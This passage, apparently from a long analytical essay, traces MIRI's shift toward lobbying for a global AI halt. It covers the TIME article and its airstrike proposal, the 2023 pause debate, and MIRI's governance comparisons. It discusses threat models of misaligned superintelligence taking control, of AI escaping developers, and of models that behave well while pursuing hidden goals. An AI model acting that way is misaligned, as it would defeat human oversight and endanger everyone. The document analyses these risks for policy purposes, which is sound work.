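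Yudkowsky also wanted the allies to announce all this well in advance. If Britain, the United States and China believed that a large Russian GPU cluster might kill everyone, they would destroy it whatever Russia threatened. The worst case would be if Russia expected them to back down, built the cluster, and then had to decide how to respond to an attack it had not foreseen. Yudkowsky blamed both world wars on this kind of uncertainty. His argument for announcing the policy holds even if he was wrong about AI, because allies who feared the cluster would need to make their intentions clear even if their fear were mistaken.

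Yudkowsky conceded to his critics that an alliance is doing something extraordinary when it declares it will strike a country outside the agreement, since most international agreements, including the one against the spread of nuclear weapons, bind only the countries that sign them. He cited Israel's 1981 destruction of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. He kept the provision for such strikes because he thought a plan that needed every country's voluntary signature was impossible, whereas a coalition of nuclear powers might conceivably act without Russia.

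### Was it a call for violence?

The charge is strongest without the word "violence." One critic on the forum called the proposal a demand for unprecedented norms that would probably lead to preventive war, and compared it to calling for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Another pointed out that countries have rarely used force over nuclear proliferation, that the cases are legally doubtful, and that nobody had ever seriously suggested risking a nuclear exchange over a treaty violation. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007 without starting a general war, but these precedents are weaker than they look because neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

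Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he was describing force used by states under rules known in advance, and that clear rules make fighting less likely. They said diplomacy and sanctions would come before any strike, and that a small country facing all the great powers would probably shut down its data centre. Bensinger thought the proposal was not unusual for someone who believes AGI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and that Yudkowsky was merely frank about what treating AGI that way involves.

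The defenders are right that Yudkowsky was not asking any private person to hurt anyone. But "enforcing a treaty" is a misleading description of bombing a country that never signed it. The remaining disagreement is about whether such a strike would be worth the risk, and a rough calculation helps show where the two sides differ.

Let p be the chance that the data centre, if left alone, leads to human extinction, and s the share of that danger the strike removes. Let q be the chance that the strike starts a nuclear war, and f the fraction of humanity that the war would kill. Counting only people now alive, the strike saves more lives than it costs if

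p × s > q × f.

If p is 10%, and s and f are each one half, the strike is worthwhile as long as the chance of nuclear war is below 10%. Many people who put the risk from AI far lower than Yudkowsky does could accept that, and several said so in the discussion. But if somebody else will soon build an equally dangerous data centre, so that the strike removes only a twentieth of the danger, the acceptable chance of nuclear war drops to 1%.

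So the result depends as much on s as on how frightening one finds AI. One critic accepted that a sufficiently important goal could justify a strike, but did not believe that bombing foreign GPU clusters would achieve it. If the attackers go on training large models themselves, s is close to zero. The airstrike therefore makes sense only after the rest of the proposal is in force, including the rule against exempting the members' own militaries. The calculation also leaves out how a nuclear war would affect the survivors' ability to cooperate. Another critic expected that after such a war over alignment, the word "alignment" would be more hated than "eugenics".

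### How people received the article

According to MIRI, the article was TIME's most visited page for a week. At a White House briefing dated 30 March (*Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023), the Fox News correspondent Peter Doocy read out the article's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked whether Jean-Pierre agreed that this did not sound good. She laughed and remarked on his delivery. "It sounds crazy, but is it?" he asked. According to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, she answered that the administration had seen the open letter, understood the concerns it raised and had a "comprehensive process in place". Her answer addressed the letter, which called for a six-month pause. Nobody at the White House responded to the article's demand for a worldwide halt, and the National Security Council, to which Jean-Pierre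 referred Fox News, had sent no comment more than 24 hours later.

Many people who already worried about AI praised Yudkowsky for saying in public what others said in private, but some objected to his certainty. The article presented his partner's grief at the thought that her daughter might not grow up as "the insider conversation". One reader also thought this was misleading, because the couple were among the most pessimistic insiders. Another reported that the prevailing reaction inside one leading AI lab was that Yudkowsky had come across as an "unhinged lunatic".

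The Existential Risk Observatory tried to measure the article's effect on ordinary readers. In April 2023 it recruited American adults through Prolific, a website that finds survey participants, and gave each group of 50 one of seven articles or videos about the danger from AI. Everyone answered the same questions before and afterwards, including an open question about the three most likely causes of human extinction. The Observatory counted the answers "robots" and "computers" as AI, but not "technology".

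Of the people who read Yudkowsky's article, 48% showed greater awareness of AI as a possible cause of extinction. The group's average estimate of the chance of extinction rose by 11 percentage points, the largest increase for any of the seven items, and its concern rose by 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. An item from The Economist had slightly larger effects on awareness (52%) and concern (1.5 points). The Fox News video about Doocy's question produced the smallest rise in concern, 0.7 points.

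With only 50 people in a group, a figure like 48% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the survey cannot show whether Yudkowsky's article worked better or worse than the one in The Economist. The 48% is also ordinary for this kind of test. In the Observatory's earlier study, outlined in *Paper Summary*, awareness rose in 26% to 64% of the people in each of ten other groups of 50, with an average of 40%. Participants also listed causes of extinction for the second time just after reading an article about AI killing everyone, which gave them a strong hint to include AI. The Observatory did not check whether the effect lasted.

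The Existential Risk Observatory's second report, *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*, covers support for a pause. Averaged over the items, the share who said labs should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months rose from 24% to 39%. Support for a government-imposed pause if the labs did not act rose from 22% to 35%. Yudkowsky's readers became 1.5 points more likely, on a ten-point scale, to vote in a referendum on a temporary pause, though that figure doesn't show which way they would vote. A commenter warned that people on Prolific are more liberal and better educated than Americans in general, and that 74% of them had preferred Biden to Trump.

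These surveys concern the open letter's proposal. The Observatory did not ask about an indefinite moratorium or airstrikes. The results are reasonable evidence that an extreme article did not put readers off the subject, but they don't measure support for what the article proposed.

### Why argue for something so unlikely?

In the second addendum, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not expect governments to adopt his policy and that he expected everyone to die. He had spent twenty years trying to create other options because he did not believe this one was really available.

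When a reader took Yudkowsky to be saying that humanity was doomed whatever it did, Bensinger said he meant that humanity was almost certainly doomed unless it changed course massively. If governments did what the article proposed, the danger would still be enormous, but the chance of survival would no longer be tiny and might even reach double digits. Yudkowsky thought they probably wouldn't, but he wanted people to make a desperate effort anyway because no other plan was much more hopeful. Bensinger expected him to welcome other long shots as well, such as a crash programme on alignment or nanotechnology, since any of them might work.

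A hypothetical example shows how this can be reasonable. If there is a 1% chance that governments impose the halt, and a 10% chance that humanity then survives when it otherwise would not, campaigning for the halt offers a 0.1% chance of survival. If alignment research also offers only 0.1%, pursuing both gives about twice the chance of either alone. Yudkowsky had dismissed a shutdown in 2021 partly because he thought the time gained from any plausible delay would be wasted. An indefinite halt avoids this problem but is much harder to achieve.

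He had also become slightly less pessimistic about the effort needed to buy time. In 2021 he thought that only cooperation on the scale of the Second World War would begin to buy a significant amount. The researcher Carl Shulman then pointed out that the supply of advanced chips depends on very few companies, and that only one, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print them. Yudkowsky conceded that an effort on the scale of the First World War might be enough to control the chips.

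In the article, Yudkowsky gives a simpler reason for writing it. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard of the danger, they tended to say that maybe nobody should build AGI. He found this saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years. He wrote that many AI researchers also expected a catastrophe but kept working because others would continue without them. He thought outsiders could solve that problem by stopping everyone at once, and that they should hear honestly what this would take.

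### The September 2023 pause debate

That autumn, people worried about AI publicly debated whether stopping would help. Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism, which promotes evidence-based ways of doing good, hosted the debate online. Scott Alexander, who summarised it in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, noted that the hosts could not find anyone to defend the open letter's simple six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter. Companies would probably need six months to prepare their next big model anyway. Meanwhile, chips would improve and countries that ignored the pause would catch up.

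Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, she reasoned, so they need to watch it fail and correct it, and a pause would leave alignment researchers with nothing stronger than GPT-4 to learn from. She thought the field had already worked under similar conditions before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when it had no general AI to study and produced mostly theory, and she cited MIRI's admission of failure as evidence that this work had little value. Since then, in her view, researchers had become fairly good at making language models behave. She added that most children turn out reasonably well even though nobody can read and change their brains the way researchers can read and change every number inside a neural network.

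She also worried, as Rohin Shah did, that hardware would pile up until development resumed. The computing power a dollar buys had been doubling about every two and a half years. At that rate, if a pause covered only training, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty, and AI might then leap ahead too fast for anyone to correct mistakes. Countries outside the pause would determine its length, because it would have to end before they caught up. Research in the pausing countries would move to illegal labs or abroad, to people who cared less about safety. She expected the pausing countries to be tempted into war, and quoted Yudkowsky's sentence about airstrikes as an illustration.

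Several participants answered that a well-behaved chatbot proves little, because training a model to say nice things could also produce one that says them while pursuing something else. They added that access to all of the model's internal numbers doesn't help much if nobody can interpret them. The debate did not settle this. Others defended the early theorists, who had got some things right before there was anything to experiment on.

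David Manheim, who wanted strict regulation, thought Belrose was too pessimistic about treaties. Countries had banned the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and there were fewer nuclear states than there would have been without arms control. Treaties often do some good without fully succeeding. Manheim also thought that safety research could continue during a moratorium, much as laboratories can study nuclear physics without testing bombs.

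Much of Belrose's argument does not apply to the halt Yudkowsky had described. She was writing about pauses that governments might realistically adopt, which she expected to leave out hardware and several major countries. Yudkowsky's halt would be worldwide, and the cap would keep anyone from legally using the better chips, but the chips would still exist. If chips kept improving for twenty years and the agreement then collapsed, the jump Belrose feared would be larger than after any short pause. An indefinite halt is safer than a pause only if it holds, or if people use the time to make the eventual restart safe.

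Matthew Barnett, another researcher, doubted that a halt could hold without intolerable consequences. He put the chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end, at between 10% and 50%. He argued that a temporary pause could easily become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months, which grew into a plan to close every plant. With AI, he thought, nobody could prove a new system safe, and the better chips accumulating during the pause would make it increasingly frightening to resume.

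Barnett compared enforcing a ban to fighting tax havens. Governments share a strong interest in closing tax havens, but some small countries remain havens because they gain so much from it. A country that developed AI alone would gain far more. He also estimated that training a human-level AI might eventually take only about 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations), which cost around $1 million in 2023. If a ban made chips about ten times as expensive, the normal fall in prices would cancel the effect in roughly a decade. Preventing better algorithms would require controlling what researchers tell one another. To maintain the ban for more than a few decades, he thought, the world would plausibly need a global police state, whose practices might continue after the ban ended. Meanwhile, people would go without the wealth and medical treatments that AI could bring.

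Barnett did not think a police state would be worse than extinction. He would accept one if a catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he found the arguments that it was imminent too abstract. He cited Bertrand Russell as a warning. After 1945, Russell was so sure a nuclear war was coming that he favoured threatening Moscow with attack unless it accepted a world government. He was wrong about the war and later changed his mind.

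Two replies addressed the concern that a pause would require a police state. One participant pointed out that nearly every country would rather give up an indefinite pause if it really required totalitarianism. Alexander thought worrying about a world dictatorship was silly, because when global treaties fail, it is usually because they go unsigned or don't work. People who dislike AI might support a ban on huge data centres, but not one that interfered with their laptops and gaming computers.

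If either reply is right, tyranny is less likely, but so is a lasting halt. If voters will abandon the ban once it reaches their laptops, Yudkowsky's cap can fall only so far before they stop supporting it. Bensinger defended a total stop in the debate, and Alexander agreed that one could gain a few decades. When Alexander entered drastic limits on computing into an online model that otherwise predicted transformative AI in 2040, the latest date he could get was 2070. That 30-year delay equals Yudkowsky's low estimate of the time needed to make superintelligence safe.

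## 2024–2025: MIRI reorganises around a halt and rejects the alternatives

In October 2023, about seven months after the TIME article, MIRI's chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon, replaced Soares as chief executive, and Soares became president. In MIRI's announcement, Soares wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he had seen few hopeful paths. Wider awareness of AI had since created new political possibilities, and he thought Bourgon was better placed to pursue them.

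### The January 2024 strategy

In January, MIRI (2024) published a strategy update in which Bourgon listed three objectives. Policy came first, and meant making it more likely that the major governments would agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Communications came next, mostly to support the policy work. Research came last. MIRI would continue some alignment research, but it had become more pessimistic that this work would produce results in time unless governments delayed AI.

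Bourgon wrote that the halt should end only once people understand AI far better than they do now and can prevent malicious or careless people from using it. Solving alignment would not be enough. In a footnote, he repeated MIRI's long-standing view that it would be a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, but warned that regulators might find it hard to tell when development could safely continue.

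If governments were not willing to impose a halt, MIRI wanted them to build an off switch, meaning the legal and technical capacity to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to. Sceptics could accept this more easily than a halt, because an official who thinks extinction unlikely may still want to be able to stop an AI project in an emergency. It would still demand a lot of governments, which would have to track AI chips to find the data centres they might need to shut down, and agree in advance on who could give the order. A halt would require much of the same preparation.

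Bourgon acknowledged that an enforceable agreement would obviously be difficult, which was why MIRI had until recently put much more hope in using an aligned AI to stop the spread of dangerous ones. He said this had changed because MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the moderate success of its public communications had given it more hope of persuading people.

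GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some MIRI staff more than they expected, and made it more plausible to them that developers could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no new ideas. In the autumn of 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when AGI would arrive. The majority expected it in under ten years. The median answer was 9 years, and the mean was 14.6, pulled up by one answer of 52 years. If the median was right, alignment researchers had until about 2032, and since 2020 MIRI had not found a research direction it believed in.

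The evidence for the other reason was mostly that prominent people had begun to take extinction seriously. Bourgon cited public warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, and a one-sentence statement from 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed it, as did hundreds of AI scientists and public figures. In December 2023, senators invited Bourgon and fifteen others to a forum on "doomsday scenarios", according to MIRI's newsletter editor, Harlan Stewart. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, began by asking everyone how likely they thought AI was to lead to a doomsday scenario.

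This is good evidence that people in power had become willing to discuss the danger, but weak evidence that they would stop AI. Nobody had to support a halt to sign the statement, and the three companies whose heads signed it went on building more powerful systems. A senator who fears AI may also conclude that the United States must build it first, as Yudkowsky had predicted in 2021.

Bourgon wrote that policy efforts were "very unlikely to save us" and that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work. Early in 2023 Bensinger had still ranked alignment above a long delay, so the order had reversed within a year. This could have happened without MIRI becoming much more hopeful. If it had given alignment a 2% chance and a halt 1%, and then swapped them, its overall outlook would have stayed the same, but most of its researchers would have been working on the wrong problem.

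### Thiergart's dissent

Lisa Thiergart, whom MIRI had recently hired to manage its research, disagreed, and Bourgon printed her objection in a footnote. The footnote's heading gives only her first name, but Bourgon thanks her by her full name elsewhere in the update.

Thiergart agreed that MIRI could help in the short term by pushing for effective regulation. Over a longer period, she thought MIRI's advantage over others was in research, and that it should keep a substantial focus there and hire more people to do experiments. She wanted much of this research to support regulators. For example, nobody knew how to write safety standards based on sound measurements of an AI system, and she thought working this out should be a priority for at least the next one or two years.

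She also disagreed about whom to persuade. MIRI planned to address the public with what she called philosophical arguments. She wanted to give technical arguments, ideally with experimental evidence, to government scientists, regulators and decision makers at the AI labs. She did not expect much from regulation in the next one to three years, and thought MIRI could do more by influencing the labs and building a scientific consensus about the danger.

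MIRI adopted part of this in early 2024, when it set up a Technical Governance Team to study the technical side of regulation. The team began with Thiergart and Peter Barnett (not the Matthew Barnett of the 2023 pause debate), and Stewart reported that it hoped to have five to eight people by the end of the year. Its first tasks included finding the limits of AI companies' own safety policies and answering requests for comment from the US standards agency NIST, the European Union and the United Nations. This work was close to the research Thiergart had asked for, but it supported a policy she had not wanted to put first.

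### "Shut it down"

In 2018 Soares had written that MIRI was not trying to persuade anyone. But in May 2024 Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, published a communications strategy whose objective is to "convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems ..." (MIRI, 2024).

Duleba explained why MIRI would not campaign in the usual way. Legislators build coalitions by giving up a little of what they want, and she feared that such compromises would weaken any law meant to keep humanity alive until the law no longer worked. She thought legislators would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children, so MIRI would tell them this directly.

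Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic, stay close to accepted opinion and save MIRI's credibility for when it mattered. She answered that many other organisations already did this, and that many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI but stated a weaker view in public. She also thought audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them. MIRI accepted that some people might dismiss it or stop inviting it to meetings, at least for a while.

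MIRI's main audience was policymakers and their staff, followed by the people who advise them, especially those with experience in national security. Duleba did not expect MIRI to convince most of the people whom governments recognise as AI experts, and did not think it needed to. She wanted to reach the general public because elected officials respond to voters. She also wanted to keep talking to technical specialists, who could hold MIRI's arguments to a high standard.

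Yudkowsky had written in 2008 that strategies depending on mass persuasion take enormous effort and a lot of luck. MIRI now depended on such a strategy, though it left much of the organising to others. Duleba ruled out investing in protests and grass-roots campaigns, which she thought did not suit MIRI's strengths. She also ruled out demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, partly because it would be too late by the time anyone could demonstrate the worst ones. MIRI was not trying to make Yudkowsky more famous. His time and energy already limited what it could do, and it hoped to find another spokesperson.

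This plan also includes the off switch, as a "less dramatic request" that MIRI would make of governments and labs while it argued for the halt. Duleba defined the off switch as advance planning, international controls on computing power strong enough to stop any dangerous AI development, and a quick procedure for using those controls. With these in place, governments could enforce a halt later.

### Staff and money

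The Agent Foundations team, whose mathematical research had been MIRI's main work from 2013, left at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained in its newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky increasingly doubted that this kind of work would produce important results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group with MIRI handling only its money and legal status, but decided that parting was best.

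MIRI described this politely and praised the team's research, but Abram Demski, one of the researchers, was blunter. In August, he wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team as part of its change of strategy. He had been out of work for a little over a month and had not yet found funding. The discussions leading up to the decision had also taken up much of the first half of his year, leaving less time for research.

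The communications team grew slowly. It began 2024 with Bensinger and Duleba and hired three more people by the end of April. By late 2025 it had about seven full-time members, counting Soares and Yudkowsky.

MIRI could afford this mainly because of large donations in 2020 and 2021. At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) expected to have spent $5.6 million that year and to have $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. It cancelled a planned fundraiser because it had spent less than expected and its investments had done well. But it did not know how many of the donors who had funded alignment research would also fund a public campaign.

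MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and finish it with $10 million left. It held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million, including $1.6 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund would give if other donors gave as much. MIRI raised just over $1.8 million and secured the full matching grant. Even if the grant came on top of the $1.8 million, the total was only about 57% of the target.

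MIRI's median forecast for its 2026 budget was about $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, with most of the rest for operations. The research figure included most of the governance work, so alignment research could account for only a small part of it. At that rate of spending, the reserves and new donations together would last about 20 months, a little less than the two years MIRI aims for. The disappointing fundraising total may mean that some former donors did not support MIRI's move into politics, or only that the target was ambitious, since MIRI had no recent fundraiser to compare it with.

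### Did the change discourage technical work?

Some readers of the January update thought MIRI was doing harm by giving up so publicly. One wrote that it had demoralised many young people who might have gone on to solve alignment. Another replied that MIRI should do what it believed would work, and not pretend to have hope to keep others trying. This reader also found the decision demoralising but planned to keep working. Nobody in the discussion counted how many people left the field or decided not to enter it, so the size of the effect is unknown.

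How much it would matter depends on what kind of delay MIRI achieves. A commenter on the announcement about Agent Foundations proposed that the goal should be to maximise a product: the length of the delay multiplied by the rate at which researchers have useful ideas about alignment. If T is the number of years available and r the progress made in each, the total is

P = T × r.

Suppose AGI is ten years away and MIRI's campaign delays it by two more, but also causes a fifth of the useful research to stop. If research had been progressing at 1 unit a year, total progress before AGI falls from 10 units to 12 × 0.8 = 9.6, so the campaign has made things slightly worse. If MIRI gets only a short slowdown, it will need the researchers it has discouraged. A smaller field would take longer to solve alignment, but an indefinite halt would give it the time. The commenter similarly concluded that concentrating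 entirely on a pause makes sense only if the pause will be nearly complete and nearly indefinite.

Another commenter asked why MIRI would not want to support research that humanity would need during the halt. A defender of the decision answered that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and might sponsor more. Its leaders had too little hope in Agent Foundations in particular. Soares and Yudkowsky went further and thought that people should not attempt alignment at all until they had found ways to make themselves smarter. On that view, little is lost when a discouraged researcher stops. Others at MIRI were more hopeful.

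The separation may have helped the mathematicians. One person drafted an open letter urging MIRI to keep the team, but did not publish it after speaking with the team's members. This person came to think the team would be better off raising its own money and choosing its own problems than working for leaders who had no hope in it. Another commenter thought that funders who disliked MIRI's politics might find it easier to support an independent group.

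A separate criticism was that MIRI knew less than it claimed about how hard alignment is. One reader, who thought a solution within ten years was possible, estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, many of them with similar backgrounds. The reader noted that physicists of the late 1800s spent decades looking for the ether because they shared a mistaken idea of absolute rest, and that Einstein made rapid progress once he dropped that idea. The example is a good reason not to treat twenty years of failure as proof that alignment is out of reach, but it does not help predict whether a similar breakthrough will come before AGI.

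Wei Dai also thought MIRI was overconfident, but supported a pause. Dai put the chance of losing most of the future's value through failed alignment at about 50%, and the chance of losing it some other way, if alignment succeeded, also at about 50%. Together these come to

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%.

Dai could therefore accept the policy without sharing MIRI's near-certainty, but worried that the certainty might discredit the policy, because errors in such a large public campaign could affect everyone who called for a pause. Another reader expected MIRI to lose credibility if alignment research seemed to go well for a few years, even if the progress was illusory. A defender of MIRI replied that it emphasised the claims policymakers could check most easily. They can confirm that alignment is unsolved and that the experts disagree about how to solve it, but it is much harder to confirm that a solution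 is generations away.

### Was MIRI suited to the new work?

MIRI had hired most of its staff to do mathematics and engineering, and some people doubted that they could run a political campaign. MIRI's own account of the first year partly supports those doubts. In *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, Mitchell Howe wrote that the new website missed its planned launch dates. The team had trouble with web developers, but its main difficulty was writing about technical and upsetting ideas for people much less familiar with them than MIRI's usual readers, and it made many false starts.

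The staff agreed on the danger and the need for a halt, but they also disagreed about those readers. The senior people had spent years arguing with clever specialists and knew how such people misunderstood MIRI, while the new writers had taught difficult subjects to ordinary audiences. Each group doubted the other's approach. By the spring, Duleba thought the disagreement was a major obstacle to publishing. Near the end of the year, she stopped managing the team to work with Yudkowsky. Some of her colleagues were disappointed by how little they had published. Howe also reported that interview requests had slowed since 2023.

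People outside MIRI noticed the low output as well. One complained that MIRI rarely answered informed sceptics, and guessed that Matthew Barnett had spent a hundred times as much effort on MIRI's arguments as MIRI had spent on his. Another thought MIRI should prioritise curious officials who were new to the subject, whose questions differed from those of forum regulars. The first person replied that AI companies would eventually send the best critics they could find to a congressional hearing, so MIRI would need arguments that stood up to them.

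Howe described 2024 as a year for building capacity, and by the end of 2025 this had produced some results. MIRI reported more productive conversations with policymakers, and several members of Congress had told it that Yudkowsky and Soares's new book had influenced their thinking. Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and Aaron Scher of the Technical Governance Team spoke to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers. Apart from these two appearances, most of the evidence is MIRI's own impressions, and MIRI said it was too early to tell how much action would follow.

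The governance work fitted MIRI's old skills better. In December 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published an analysis suggesting that "catch-up" algorithmic progress, which lets later developers match an existing AI with less computing power, might be as fast as 60-fold a year. The earlier example of a group with a thousandth of the leader's compute assumed that algorithms improved 3-fold and chips 1.33-fold each year, so the group would need about five years to match the leader's existing AI. If algorithms improved 60-fold a year and chips still improved 1.33-fold, it would need about 19 months. Estimating this rate is a technical problem, and the rate affects how quickly a treaty's limits on computing would have to fall.

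### Four courses for governments

In May 2025 the team published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), which compares four broad ways governments might respond to advanced AI and lists about 400 related research questions. Barnett and Scher wrote on behalf of their team, not MIRI as a whole.

They rate each course against four kinds of catastrophe, using judgement rather than calculation. In a loss of control, AI takes power from humanity in pursuit of its own goals, which probably leads to extinction. In misuse, malicious or careless people cause a catastrophe with AI, for example by making a biological weapon. The other two are a war between great powers and "lock-in", in which the world becomes stuck with something terrible, such as a stable global dictatorship.

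| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

**Light touch** is roughly the present arrangement, in which governments leave most decisions to AI companies. It requires the least effort and brings economic benefits soonest. But the companies race one another, and Barnett and Scher expect foreign governments to steal their most powerful models. Companies may also release such models for anyone to use. Barnett and Scher doubt that AI will produce defences as fast as weapons, as some people hope, because a biological weapon seems much easier to make than to defend against. They also don't expect the arrangement to last, since governments will want more control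 once AI has a large effect on national security.

In a **US national project**, the American government would take over AI development, keep the technology from other countries and try to reach superintelligence first. It might then use its advantage to shut down every rival project. Barnett and Scher take this idea largely from Dario Amodei and from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Bensinger had already argued against Aschenbrenner's version in 2024 and proposed that the United States instead lead an international alliance to halt progress.

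Such a project can fail in seven ways. It could lose its lead, let dangerous abilities spread to terrorists, provoke a war, or find that it lacks the hardware or the methods to go further. It could build a misaligned AI, or an aligned one that doesn't give it a decisive advantage, for example because the AI could not stop another country's nuclear retaliation. Finally, the people in charge might abuse their power, or be unable to use it for political reasons. If the project had a 90% chance of avoiding each failure, and the chances were independent, it would succeed a little less than half the time. At 80%, it would succeed about one time in five. Not every failure would be a disaster, since a project that ran out of hardware would leave everyone alive.

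The **threat of sabotage** is a kind of deterrence. Barnett and Scher base it on *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. The United States and China would each threaten to disrupt any project of the other's that became too powerful, by hacking it or, in an extreme case, by destroying its data centres. This needs less cooperation than a treaty, but it works only if

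time to notice + time to disrupt < time the rival needs to gain a decisive advantage.

A rival can now notice a frontier project fairly easily because such a project uses many thousands of advanced chips. If AI begins to speed up its own development, the time a rival has to respond may shrink to weeks. The project's security also has to be good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough to let in foreign spies. Even if the threats worked, they could lead to war. MIRI's *Summary*, a later account of the four courses published in April 2026, added that countries no longer racing for military advantage could still build dangerous AI for economic reasons.

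The remaining course is the **off switch and halt**. Barnett and Scher want countries to build the off switch early and expect them to need it eventually. They divide the halt into three stages. In the first, governments deal with the emergency that started the halt, if there was one, such as an AI escaping from its developers. The second is a pause of months or years. The United States might begin it alone if it were far enough ahead, but otherwise would have to begin it together with China. Governments use the pause to set up the third stage, a moratorium that could last for decades. They could also build an off switch with several levels, so that they could respond to a smaller danger without stopping everything.

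This is the only course without a "high" rating in the table. It still gets a "medium" for lock-in, because whoever controls the off switch could misuse it. Barnett and Scher think a treaty that binds all its members equally is the least dangerous way to run a halt, and much safer than letting a single victorious country impose one on everyone else. They cite the ban on biological weapons and the agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer as precedents. They admit that neither is a close match, since AI will be extremely valuable until countries have to stop.

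The comparison is a little unfair to the other courses, because Barnett and Scher rate a halt that governments have agreed to and can enforce. They list its political and technical feasibility separately, as assumptions a reader might reject. If no such agreement is possible, none of the four courses is acceptably safe by their standards, and the sensible response would be to make the most likely one less dangerous. They include many questions about how to do that, but expect this work to reduce the risk much less than work toward a halt.

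They also assume that alignment is hard. Someone who thinks it is easy would lower the ratings for loss of control, but the national project would still carry a high risk of war and dictatorship, and light touch would still carry a high risk of misuse. To approve of light touch, they would also have to think that people can defend themselves against AI-designed weapons. The case against racing is more robust than the case for a halt because it does not depend entirely on misaligned AI.

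In the *Summary*, MIRI presented the team's conclusion as its own position. It called a global halt the only sufficient response and repeated that governments should begin with an off switch if a halt was not yet politically possible.

### One project for the whole world

On 15 September 2025, MIRI published a reply to the idea of a compromise in which governments would ban frontier AI everywhere except in one international laboratory, whose researchers would have no competitors and could take as long as they liked. MIRI wrote that even with tight international controls and a ban on all other development, by far the most likely outcome was that everyone would die.

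Yudkowsky and Soares explained their objection to an international AI laboratory in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compared the laboratory to an international collaboration of alchemists. If no alchemist knows how to turn lead into gold, putting them all in one building with an agreed plan will not help. In their view, nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, so it makes no difference who is in charge.

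A laboratory with no competitors could still decline to build anything dangerous until its researchers did know. Yudkowsky and Soares doubted that it would. They feared that its directors would see approving research as part of their job, or would not want to refuse brilliant people promising a cure for cancer. The directors would have to turn down thousands of proposals, probably for decades, without exception.

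A small rate of error is enough to make this frightening. Suppose that 1,000 of the proposals would lead to a fatal AI, and that the directors wrongly approve each one with a probability of 0.1%. The chance that they approve at least one is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If they were ten times as careful, it would still be almost 10%. These figures assume that the mistakes are independent and that nobody catches one later.

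Yudkowsky and Soares cited two disasters. Chernobyl's operators had attempted their safety test in 1982, 1984 and 1985 before the 1986 attempt destroyed the reactor. Three months earlier, NASA had launched the space shuttle Challenger after several postponements, and the crew died. The two men suggested, not very seriously, that three delays might be the most that people can bear.

They admitted that they knew less about institutions than about AI, and their examples are not strong evidence. They chose two delays that ended in disaster and did not count the launches and tests that managers repeatedly postponed and then carried out safely or cancelled. The pressure they describe is real, but it would also affect the officials enforcing a halt, who would face decades of requests for exemptions. Those officials would have one advantage, because their job would be to prevent dangerous AI, while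 the directors of a laboratory would be expected to produce something.

Barnett and Scher had been less definite about such a laboratory in May, when they left open whether AI development might resume through one cautious project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, once a halt had given people enough time. This is compatible with rejecting a laboratory now. But when asked how humanity should eventually build superintelligence if not through an international coalition, Yudkowsky and Soares recommended making adults more intelligent.

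MIRI's 2017 plan had depended on a single well-run project with a large enough lead over its competitors to have time for safety. An international laboratory, with all other development banned, would have the largest lead possible and might be more legitimate than a private company or one country's government. By 2025 MIRI thought that even such a laboratory would probably kill everyone. It no longer saw lack of time as a good project's main problem. It thought the researchers would not know how to use the extra time, and their directors would probably not let them wait until they did.

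Some of the 2017 plan survives in the team's questions about a US national project. Barnett and Scher suggest that such a project might be much safer if it aimed at one specific strategic capability and made its AIs no more intelligent than that capability required, instead of building a superintelligence and then finding a use for it. This is close to MIRI's old idea of a task AI. They offer it as a way to make a reckless project somewhat less reckless, not as an endorsement of the project.

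MIRI's defenders did not reject the reasoning behind the old plan either. In the discussion of the January 2024 update, one of them told Dai that if people could easily use AI for a concrete task such as building nanotechnology, the priority should be to use it to prevent anyone else from destroying the world. This defender would not have reduced that plan's chance of success at all to make an agreement between the United States and the European Union more likely. They preferred an agreement because they thought humans would very probably be unable to control the first superintelligences.

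## September 2025: the book and the objections to its remedy

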